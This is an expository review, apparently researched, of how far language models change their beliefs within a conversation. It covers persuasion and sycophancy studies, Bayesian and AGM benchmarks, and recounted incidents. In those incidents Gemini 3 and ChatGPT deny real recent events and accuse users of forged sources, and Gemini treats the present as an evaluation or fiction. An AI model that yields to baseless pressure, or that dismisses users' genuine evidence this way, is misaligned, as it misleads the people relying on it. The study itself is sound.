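Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more ambitious case against learning from context. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new ways of understanding the world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, started with random weights and built such understanding by playing against itself until it was an expert. A person can build it between the ages of 15 and 35 and become a leading scientist. In Byrnes's view, no set of notes could replace those 20 years, and no amount of context could turn GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, into one of its much stronger successors.

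Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which a model is given a huge textbook in its context, about a new science unlike anything in its training data, while its weights stay fixed. He is confident that the model could not understand the science, criticise it and develop it further. He therefore doubts that a group of brilliant AI systems, sealed off for a century with nothing but longer contexts, would develop whole new fields of research, as a group of human geniuses would.

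Byrnes imagines training a transformer to copy another program as that program learns to play a video game over a million rounds. If the transformer's weights were then frozen, it could keep improving as the other program would only by using its temporary activations to reproduce the effects of millions of weight updates in a different network. Byrnes accepts, citing von Oswald and colleagues, that a transformer can imitate a few steps of learning this way, but he thinks the only practical way to get the result of millions of steps is to run them. He says a language model can write like someone who has studied a branch of mathematics for a month, but it can't reproduce how that person learned it, at least not in a way that would extend to years of work in an unfamiliar field.

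Cotter and Conwell proved that fixed weights in a suitable network can imitate a learning algorithm, but not that training can find those weights. Their theorem is therefore compatible with Byrnes's claim that ordinary training won't find them when the algorithm is large and runs for millions of steps. Younger and colleagues' success with small families of functions doesn't settle whether that claim is true.

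One critic asked Byrnes whether in-context learning, if it is roughly Bayesian, is a poor approximation or works well until it runs out of capacity. Byrnes took no position on the quality of the approximation. He answered that a Bayesian learner is only as good as the hypotheses it can consider, and that the true hypothesis in his examples lies far outside them, however long the context. This is the zero-probability problem again, applied to whole sciences. Whether the problem arises depends on what a large model can represent by combining familiar ideas, which Byrnes estimates by judgement rather than measurement.

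Another critic described an agent that saves new facts in a database and looks them up when it needs them. Such an agent might eventually store the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet, and the critic asked why that shouldn't count as learning. Byrnes replied that people could call it what they liked, but it wasn't the kind of learning he meant. His reply leaves open how far this method could go in practice, because people also learn a good deal by combining ideas they already have with facts they look up. A third criticism was that the real complaint might be about understanding. If a frozen model lacks true understanding, letting its weights change may not supply it. And if continual learning did produce understanding, the resulting model could be frozen and still understand.

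Even if Byrnes is right about new sciences, his argument may have little to do with why models fail to change their minds about ordinary facts. A model can accept that a bridge has closed without a new way of thinking, because it already has the ideas of a bridge, a closure and a detour, and has read about thousands of closed roads. The same is true of a wrong date, a bug in a program or a change of prime minister. In each case, the model can already represent both the old belief and the new one, so the evidence only has to shift probability from one to the other.

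Some disagreements fall in between. In the eighteenth century, many chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from things on fire. To accept that burning uses up oxygen, they had to rearrange much of what they knew, and no single observation could do that for them. A user who brings an original theory to a frozen model may run into the limit Byrnes describes. An observer would find it hard to tell this limit from stubbornness, because the model would keep giving the conventional answer in both cases.

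## How far do models' beliefs move during a conversation?

Researchers have tested dozens of models and found that context often changes their answers a great deal, sometimes after a single message. This is evidence against the idea that frozen weights keep a model's beliefs in place. It is harder to say whether the answers change by the right amount, because the same model can change its answers a lot after one kind of message and hardly at all after another.

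### Debate, persuasion and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a set of questions, gave them a task, and then asked the same questions again. They measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposing statements or rate its agreement from 0 to 100. They also measured beliefs through behaviour, by having the model choose an action or software tool that implied support for one side, much as picking a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. A second model, GPT-5-mini, judged which side the choice favoured.

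Two of the activities were attempts to change the model's mind. In the debates, two models took opposite sides and argued however they liked. In the persuasion trials, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another using a single technique, such as giving information or encouraging empathy. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 possibly unsafe requests that one model would answer and another would refuse.

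In the other two activities, which involved no persuasion, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched the same subjects on the web. They then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control and abortion. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
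| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of debate, and 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. In both cases, it moved about 29 points on average on the 100-point scale. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political answers just from reading. Web research had less effect, changing 1.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs and 10.8% of Grok 4's. Geng and colleagues think this is because research programs copy only short excerpts and summaries into the context, partly for copyright reasons.

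The answers shifted in the political direction of the texts, whether conservative or progressive. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng writes that Grok 4 shifted after "being trained on" conservative philosophy, but in the experiment it only read the texts, and its weights stayed the same.

Models' stated beliefs and behaviour changed by different amounts. In debates, GPT-5 changed more of its statements than its choices, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. Stated beliefs mostly shifted in the first few rounds of persuasion, whereas behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Someone who only asked a model for its opinion could therefore miss part of the change.

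These figures don't show whether the models' beliefs improved, because moral dilemmas and political surveys have no answer key. Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models were responding to relevant information, by blanking out the sentences closest in meaning to the survey topics. On the conservative texts in this test, Grok 4's shift was 90% both with the full text and without the 200 most relevant sentences. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information. But the 50 most relevant sentences alone also produced a shift of 90%, so either the framing or the specific information may be enough to shift the model's answers.

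*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful. Each question had a reference answer, and GPT-4o wrote arguments for the wrong one. After up to four persuasive messages, GPT-4o-mini had resisted on 84% of the general knowledge questions but only 43% of the medical ones. Llama 3.2-3B, a very small model, resisted on 4% and 2% respectively, and most of its changes came right after the first message.

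Larger models were not always firmer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted 49% of the time on average, and the 72-billion-parameter version 33%. Instructions made a big difference. On questions where models had given way before, telling GPT-4o-mini to keep its correct answers in the face of persuasive arguments raised its resistance from 60% to 95%, without any change to its weights. Fixed weights evidently don't fix how persuadable a model is. (Huang and colleagues tested no frontier models, so their percentages say little about the best models of late 2026.)

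Models can be talked out of even elementary facts. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressed models to deny that the Earth is round or that 2 + 2 = 4, and offered no evidence against either. In one conversation, the tester got a model to agree that they were friends and that friends trust each other, then used this to get it to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Models available in February 2026 held out longer than those available in October 2025, but Sokol and colleagues still found conversations in which they gave in. Because they were searching for conversations that would work, their results don't show how common such reversals are.

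### When a user objects without evidence

Early tests found that models often changed their answers when a person said "You're wrong" without giving a reason, even though this is very little evidence. Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, in which the question "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation that found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases.

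The best recent models do much better. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models correct student solutions to 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up many bridges and roofs. The student insisted that the work was wrong, said that friends, a professor and the answer key all disagreed with it, and demanded to know where the mistake was. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, did so only 46.5% of the time.

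Some of those failures could reflect weak engineering skills, so Apostolakis and colleagues looked separately at problems the model had already solved by itself. Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6% of the correct solutions to these problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected 50%. The two Gemini models solved 95% and 92% of the problems, so skill does not explain the gap between their rejection rates. Apostolakis and colleagues did not test what happens when the student asks neutrally about correct work, so they cannot rule out that some models are simply too quick to find fault.

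In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 moral judgements. They replayed a question and the model's answer to it, added one line from a user, and asked for the answer again. They then did the same without the user's line, and subtracted the rate at which answers changed without the line from the rate with it.

When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the comparison. When the user mildly disputed the answer without stating another one, the difference was only 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the dispute, and Claude Opus 5 hardly moved in either case. The wording of the objection can therefore change how models rank by sycophancy.

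Huang and Zhang also measured how settled each judgement was by asking the model the same question 21 times. A user's opinion had about 40 points more effect when the answers were divided than when they were all the same. Some difference is reasonable, because evidence that is four times as likely if an answer is wrong should lower a 50% belief in that answer to 20%, but a 99% belief only to 96%. But Claude Sonnet 5 showed a 17.5-point shift on questions it had answered the same way all 21 times, which is harder to defend.

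An objection can also help by prompting a model to check a wrong answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured how often four small open models abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones after the same objection, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14% and corrected 43%.

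Let a be the share of questions that a model first gets right, k the share of those right answers it abandons, and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. The objection changes its accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak.

Qwen3-4B began with 66% of its answers right. With long replies, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). A model with the same two rates that began above 76% would have lost accuracy, because it would have had more right answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to correct.

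Tran found much less self-correction. He separated what a user does (ask again, agree or object) from any answer the user supplies. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers when asked once to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model corrected between 75% and 95% of the 81, depending on the phrasing.

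Lee's and Tran's results probably differ because they asked different kinds of questions. Lee's models had four options to choose from and room to work through them again, while Tran asked for short answers from memory. A model can redo a calculation, but if it has learned the wrong birthplace for an actor, more thinking won't supply the right one.

Tran also gave the models single sentences found by a search program, which is close to the comparison between evidence and insistence needed to test the first prediction. Sentences containing the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors that had persisted through repeated questioning, while sentences without it corrected at most 12%. However, a plausible wrong answer from the user also overturned many right answers.

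### Comparing models with Bayes' rule

Researchers need problems where they can calculate the ideal response to say how far a belief should have moved. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built several such problems and tested seven open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest problem, a model saw the flips of a biased coin one message at a time and predicted the next flip. The researchers read the probability of heads directly from the network's output.

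The ideal prediction is the one given earlier for a coin of unknown bias, (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). Suppose a coin lands heads three quarters of the time:

- After 3 heads in 4 flips, the prediction is 4/6, or 67%.
- After 15 heads in 20 flips, it is 16/22, or 73%.
- After 75 heads in 100 flips, it is 76/102, or 75%.

If a model gives 60% after 20 flips, it has moved in the right direction but is 13 points short, which is under-revision. If it gives 95%, it has overshot by 22 points, which is over-revision. Samanta and colleagues averaged such gaps to score each model.

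The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases. The smaller models' predictions tended to stay too close to 50%. The larger models often went too far, predicting close to 0% or 100% when the flips supported a much more moderate estimate. They did this even though their weights were just as fixed as the smaller models' weights.

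The overshooting also appeared in a medical task, where models judged how urgently a patient needed care. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models labelled between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies. In another task, the models had to use a series of a person's film ratings to identify which of four types of viewer that person was, then predict their rating of another film. The largest Llama model was closer to the ideal than the smallest when identifying the viewer's type, but further from it when predicting the rating. Some gap was unavoidable because the calculated ideal used more detailed information than the models had, but better beliefs about the viewer still did not reliably lead to better predictions.

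Samanta and colleagues also found a bias towards the user. They took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models either read the facts in neutral instalments or got them from a simulated user, replying along the way. In conversation, they gave a lower probability that the user was at fault. The bias was strongest early on, when the facts were still ambiguous, and it shrank in the larger models as evidence against the user came in.

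The conversations made the models less accurate when the user was at fault and more accurate when the user was not, so overall accuracy changed little for most of them. The models' final verdicts were similar whether the user was apologetic or defensive, so talking to the person involved seems to have been enough to bias them. All seven models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

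### Changing one belief without disturbing the rest

Bayes' rule deals with degrees of belief. AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, deals with beliefs that are either held or not held, and with how the others should change when one of them does. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* describes its guiding idea as "minimal change", which means accepting the new information and keeping as much as possible of what you believed before.

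*AGM-Bench* uses 2,400 artificial reasoning problems to test whether models follow six of the theory's rules, or postulates. Suppose a model believes that a bridge is open and that the library closes at six, and a user says the bridge has closed.

- **Success:** the model now believes that the bridge is closed.
- **Consistency:** its beliefs don't contradict one another, provided that the new information doesn't contradict itself.
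- **Inclusion:** it adds nothing beyond the new belief and what follows from combining it with the old ones.
- **Vacuity:** if the news had contradicted nothing, the model would have kept all its old beliefs.
- **Extensionality:** a logically equivalent statement, such as "The bridge is not open", would have had the same effect.
- **Preservation:** unrelated beliefs survive, so the model still believes that the library closes at six.

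The seven models in the test nearly always satisfied Success and Consistency, but they regularly broke Inclusion and Preservation. They accepted the new information but changed too much else. This fits the 2024 test *Belief Revision*, in which about 30 models generally struggled to revise their conclusions appropriately. According to Sokol and colleagues, those models sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes kept them when the evidence warranted a change.

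A high score on Success is weak evidence that a model revises its beliefs well, because a model that believed everything its users said would pass. The 2026 survey *From Doyle to AGM* includes the criticism that AGM theory requires full deference to new information. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that AGM describes rational revision, so real-world exceptions to its rules count as irrational. But someone who refuses to believe a known liar breaks the Success rule for a good reason. For chatbots, the rule makes sense only when the new information deserves to be believed.

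The original theory also sets few rules for several revisions in a row. *AGM-Bench* therefore adds rules from the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. One implies that if a user says the bridge is closed and then says it is open after all, the model should end up with the same beliefs as if it had heard only the second statement.

Models did badly at revising their beliefs. The same models kept information that a later message had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but their performance fell faster over a series of revisions. Keeping retracted information is a form of stubbornness, but the information came from the problem itself, so the models cannot have been holding on to an opinion formed in training.

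### Are these real changes of belief?

Someone who thinks frozen weights keep a model's beliefs fixed could object that none of these experiments changed a belief. The models might have been agreeing out of politeness, or playing a role the conversation suggested.

Politeness does account for some apparent changes. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B began about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it gave up only 20% of its correct answers to general knowledge questions, so counting apologies would have greatly overestimated how often it changed its mind. Lee instead read the probabilities of the four possible answers at the end. After each persuasive message, Huang and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question, read the answer from the model's probabilities, and left the question and answer out of the rest of the conversation. The changes they counted were therefore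 more than polite phrasing. Geng and colleagues went further and recorded what the models chose to do.

None of these methods rules out role-play, because the model still has the whole conversation in its context when it makes its final choice, and it could be answering questions and making decisions in character. Measuring the network's activity doesn't settle the matter either. The reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found was mostly confined to the subject of the conversation, as one would expect from either role-play or a real change of mind about that subject.

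Tran doubts that there is a single thing to measure. He tracked four signs of confidence in the same conversations: the confidence that the model stated, the probability of the words in its answer, a classifier fitted to its activations, and the probability it gave when asked whether its own answer was true. They often moved in different directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier's score rose when the model corrected an error, but also when it repeated one, so it seemed to follow the model's commitment to an answer and not the truth. (This did not hold up in most of the other models.)

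One of Tran's results does look like compliance without belief. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced a right answer with a user's wrong suggestion, the probability it gave to its own answer being true fell by 0.85 on average, so it apparently did not rate the suggestion as true.

The best evidence of real revision comes from an arithmetic task. Huang and Zhang asked models to follow a short program through several rounds and say whether a number ended up above a threshold. When nobody objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of its second answers. Under four of the six politely worded challenges, that share rose to between 70% and 91%, and the great majority of the replies with working reached the right answer. It also gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite when a user stated a contrary opinion, and its replies without working almost always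 switched to the user's side.

Both models changed their answers under pressure, but only Sonnet 4.6 usually had a good reason to. The objection led it to check its answer, and its calculation gave it evidence for the change. Role-play doesn't explain this well, because a model that was only playing along would have given up its right answers as readily as its wrong ones.

Users complain about what a model says and does, and in these experiments that often changed. Freezing the weights would therefore be a poor explanation of stubbornness within a conversation, even if all the other shifts were role-play.

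## Why do models deny events that happened after their training data ends?

The idea that frozen weights make models stubborn seems most plausible when a model denies recent news. Its weights were trained on data from before the event, and it insists the event didn't happen even when a user describes it.

### The model that did not believe it was 2025

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, got early access to Google's Gemini 3 and told it the year was 2025. The model rejected this. Its training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Karpathy then gave it articles and images from 2025. By his account, it accused him of making them with generative AI, gave reasons why real Wikipedia entries were fake, and cited small details in image search results as signs of forgery.

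Then Karpathy noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's web search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini 3 ran searches, accepted that he had been right and, as Digital Watch reports, apologised.

Gemini 3's weights stayed the same between the refusal and the apology, and only the context changed. If frozen weights had been enough to maintain the belief, the search results would have failed to change it, just as the articles had.

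This was a single conversation, and it doesn't show why the search results made the difference. They were new evidence and also came from a new source, so either could have been the reason. Karpathy also suspected that he had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, which is the set of instructions a developer puts into the context before the user's first message. If that prompt gave an old date, the false belief came partly from the context.

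Other users found Gemini treating the present as fiction. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a user's account of the newly released model, describes an attempt to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the reasoning summary that Google displays, the model treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as an imaginary product. In February 2026, another user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. Its answer named the right man and showed no sign of disbelief, but its reasoning had called the search results, dated 2026, a sign of satire or an alternate reality.

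An earlier model, Gemini 2.5, went further. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes showing it a picture from a security camera. When it objected that the year was wrong, the user played along and eventually convinced it that someone in 2025 was sending information to a model in April 2024. It accepted the user's evidence, but to keep believing it was in 2024, it gave up a much safer belief, that messages don't travel back in time.

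Users in the same thread noticed that Gemini's consumer website gave the right date, while the version on Google's site for developers gave the year as 2024. One user explained that the consumer version had tools for looking things up. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a similar difference in 2026. A Gemini coding agent produced made-up links for a web page about current events and described 2026 as being in the future, whereas the consumer website provided real, up-to-date links.

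### Denials of major news in 2026

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. New York time that day, Wired magazine asked four AI services why it had happened. Claude and Gemini answered correctly. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation, according to the Wired passages in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question.

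The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blamed the technology in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. He told Wired that language models without other tools are "inevitably stuck in the past, tied to when they are trained". A reader agreed in the comments that this was an inherent limitation of the models' "frozen architecture".

That is true of a model that has only its weights to rely on. But Claude and Gemini answered correctly that same morning, though their models were frozen too, and ChatGPT was also answering correctly within hours. Marcus suspected that OpenAI's staff had patched the problem by hand, while some Slashdot readers pointed out that chatbots search the web when people ask about current events. Either way, a few hours is far too little time to train a new model. The news was only hours old when Wired asked, so even a model retrained every night would have missed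 it.

*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April 2026 post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a conversation in which ChatGPT, more than three months after Maduro's capture, still maintained that he was in power. The blogger listed CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR, the US Congress website and several other sources. ChatGPT replied that such an event would have dominated every front page and led to emergency UN sessions, and that none of this had happened. It suggested that the list might come from software that had assembled a false consensus, or from vandalised Wikipedia pages.

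The same month, the writer Abe Gurko described in *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out* how he had asked ChatGPT to edit an article that mentioned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. ChatGPT told him that the mayor was Eric Adams, whom Mamdani had replaced on 1 January. It conceded after a long argument. But when Gurko showed it an article he had written about the argument, it warned him not to publish because, it said, Adams was the mayor.

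People publish conversations like these because they are strange, so the published examples are weak evidence of how common denials are. Experiments are better evidence.

### Setting a document against what a model learned

Experiments on knowledge conflict usually begin by finding out what a model already believes. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, asked each question in several wordings and kept an answer only if the model gave it every time and rejected the alternative. They then asked again with a passage in the context that contradicted the answer.

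According to Sun and colleagues, early studies from 2021 and 2022 found that models tended to keep their trained answers. A 2023 study found that they often switched if the contrary evidence was coherent and convincing. Work from 2024 with realistic documents found that models updated more reliably than artificial tests had suggested, but were more likely to stick to their original answer if it appeared anywhere in the document, even in passing.

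Sun and colleagues varied how plausible the contradiction was. One of their examples concerns the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model's original answer is that a boulder made the grooves, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge to choose among four answers. It gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. So a passage often changed GPT-5.2's answer even though the model had been told to ignore it.

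That isn't necessarily gullible, because the questions came from collections in which more than one answer is acceptable. GPT-5.2 also had the reverse problem, failing to fully set aside what it had learned in training. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with passages that implausibly contradicted it than with passages it agreed with.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested how much the strength of the trained belief matters. He took 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed *The Dark Knight*. He used views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how often a model had seen each fact in training. He then gave five models a single sentence stating a false answer. In one test, the sentence came before the question. In another, it came after the model had answered, and was presented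 as a new source that disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, he told the models to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. "Famous" questions are the third with the most page views, and "obscure" questions are the third with the fewest.

| Model | Famous, sentence alone | Obscure, after answering | Famous, after answering | Told to use own knowledge |
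|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

Most of the models followed a lone sentence almost every time, however famous the subject. Fame began to matter once the model had given its own answer and learned that a source disagreed. For Claude, Jeripity Venkata estimated that each unit of log popularity multiplies the odds of following the sentence by e^(−0.391), or 0.68. If a subject has 100 times as many page views as another, its log popularity is about 4.6 units higher, and the odds fall to about a sixth. Starting from a 95% chance of following, or 19 to 1, that leaves roughly 3 to 1, or 76%. (DeepSeek's figures after answering are low partly because it gave neither answer about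 a quarter of the time.)

Instructions had by far the largest effect on whether models followed the false sentence. All five models followed it almost every time when told to use only the document, but Claude and GPT-5.5 followed it less than 8% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. The instructions were only a sentence or two long, and the models' weights did not change.

Plausibility mattered here too. Llama was the only model that often resisted the lone sentence, and some of the claims it rejected were impossible, such as that a director who died in 1954 had made the television series *Breaking Bad*. It also defended right answers more than wrong ones, roughly as a sensible person would. In a version of the test where a single message reminded it of its earlier answer, it gave up 83% of its wrong answers and 57% of its right ones. The other four models showed no clear difference.

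Trained beliefs also differ in how consistent they are. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) separates conflicts between memory and context from conflicts within memory, which arise when the training data contradicts itself. Facts that change over time are an obvious source of conflicts within memory, because old and new articles name different mayors. Jeripity Venkata tried to measure these conflicts by counting edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, an open database of facts, and found that the count predicted nothing. But his questions were about facts that don't change, such as who directed a film, so they are a poor guide to questions about who holds office.

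### How memory and context compete inside a model

Attention layers make several sets of comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices, and researchers call each set a head. Sun and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found some heads mainly draw on what the model learned in training and others mainly draw on the context. Removing or altering particular heads changed which of the two the model's answer followed. Jeripity Venkata notes that a head can do some of both.

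The weights in both sets of attention heads are fixed after training, so the model can still either follow a document or ignore it, depending on the text.

Gemini 3 rejected a pile of articles, while most models in the experiments based their answers on a single sentence. One reason may be that a model can pass the experiments without believing what it reads. If a sentence names a film's director and the model is then asked who directed the film, it can treat the exercise as reading comprehension. Karpathy, by contrast, was asking Gemini 3 to accept something about its own situation.

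A model's sense of the current date may also be unusually hard to change. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that models acquire a declarative notion of the present in post-training and a separate, associative one in pre-training. Pre-training embeds the associative notion deeply because ordinary language is full of clues about when it was written. In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, a test of the associative notion gave the year their training data ended to within 0.85 years on average. Existing methods of updating the declarative notion had little effect on the associative one, which relies on different internal mechanisms.

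A model could therefore repeat the right date from its system prompt and still treat everything from that year as suspect. This would fit the newsletter case, where Gemini 3 had the date in its context and concluded that the date was part of a story. But nobody has shown that this is what happened.

### When is it reasonable to doubt the user?

Some of this doubt is sensible. People lie to chatbots, test them and pass on rumours, and a model that believed every report of a captured president would be easy to fool. Bayes' rule can show how much doubt is justified.

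Suppose a model puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 against some surprising event. A user says it happened. Users are three times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false, so their word multiplies the odds by 3. Then the model finds the event in a search result that is 10,000 times as likely to exist if the event happened. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the model has seen | Odds in favour | Probability |
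|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The user's word | 3 to 1,000 | 0.3% |
| The user's word and the search result | 30 to 1 | 97% |

An ideal reasoner would seem stubborn to this user until the search, then change its mind completely. Gemini 3 behaved much like this, and its weights stayed the same throughout.

The user might try to help by pasting in articles. How much they are worth depends on how easily the user could have faked them:

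strength of the articles = P(articles, if the event happened) / P(articles, if it did not).

The top of this fraction can't exceed 1, so if one in 50 users who falsely claimed the event happened would also forge articles about it, the strength can't exceed 50. The user's word has already brought the odds to 3 to 1,000, so the articles can raise them to 150 to 1,000 at most, a probability of about 13%. More articles add almost nothing if someone who forged the first would readily forge the rest. The number of articles matters less than whether they come through independent channels. This limit doesn't apply to a search that the model runs itself, because the user doesn't control the results.

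A search corrects the model only if the model trusts the results. Suppose the model thinks it may be in a test, and that there is a one in ten chance of the test showing it false results that confirm the event. Confirming results are then at most ten times as likely if the event happened as if it didn't, and by themselves they raise the probability only to about 1%. This may explain why a search convinced Karpathy's model, while another user's Gemini dismissed its search results as satire. It also suggests that training a model to be suspicious of its users or surroundings could make it much harder to correct.

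The real denials are unreasonable in several ways. First, the models start with the wrong odds for the date. Odds of 1,000 to 1 may be reasonable for the capture of a president, but they make no sense for the passing of a year, because developers release models months after the training data ends and people then use them for months or years. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, so no member of the public could have used it in 2024. A well-informed model should have expected the year to be at least 2025 before Karpathy said anything.

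Denials make little sense for the mayor of New York either. The city elects a mayor every four years, and an election was due in November 2025, so a model whose knowledge stopped before then should have said in April 2026 that it did not know who was mayor.

ChatGPT's argument about Maduro contains a more interesting mistake. It reasoned that a huge event would leave a huge trail, and that it knew of no trail. That would be good evidence if its knowledge were current. But if the capture happened after the training data ended, the data would contain no reports of it whether or not it had happened. The two probabilities are

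P(no reports in the data, if it happened) = 1

P(no reports in the data, if it did not) = 1.

The training data would contain no record of the event whether or not it happened, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the missing record should leave the odds unchanged. ChatGPT treated it as close to decisive. A fresh search that found nothing would have been evidence against the event, because it should have turned up three months of world news.

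The last mistake is to ignore how likely each explanation for the evidence was to begin with. Forged Wikipedia entries, doctored thumbnails and a hoax attributed to half a dozen news organisations are all possible, but each additional forgery makes the whole story less likely, unless a single cause would produce all of them. In the extreme case, a model accepts time travel when it should have revised its belief about the current date.

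When the answer is this uncertain and a search tool is available, it makes sense to search. Even without a search tool, ChatGPT could have said that it knew of no such event but that its knowledge might be out of date. It told the blogger that it should have given almost exactly this response, then kept insisting that Maduro was in power.

### An old starting point

The weights do explain where these arguments began. With nothing else in its context, a model can draw only on what it learned before its training data ended. Because its weights are frozen, it starts every new conversation with the same knowledge, which becomes more outdated each month until a new model replaces the old one.

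In the Bayesian example, this accounts for the 1 to 1,000 odds. The weights also influence how much the model relies on a user's statement or a search result, but freezing them doesn't force that reliance to be low. Gemini 3 relied on its search results enough to reverse its position. Marcus was right that a model's training ties it to the past, but the model can still accept newer information during a conversation.

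Developers try to use system prompts to help models accept newer events sooner. A line giving today's date is easy to add and should let a model infer that its knowledge is old, but it doesn't always work. In the newsletter case, the prompt gave the right date, and Gemini 3 took it as evidence that the situation was invented. Even a model that accepts that it is November 2025 can't learn from the date what has happened since its training data ended.

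A developer can also put news into the system prompt. A sentence about Maduro's capture would have given ChatGPT evidence against its outdated information, and a developer's statement ought to carry more weight than an anonymous user's. But nobody can predict everything users will ask about, and someone has to keep the news current. It might help more to tell the model that its knowledge is months or years old, that recent news will often look surprising, and that it should check before denying anything. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, a change of instructions reduced how often Claude followed a document from 100% to 8%, so a prompt like that could plausibly have a large effect, provided the model believes it.

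### Discounting evidence about its surroundings

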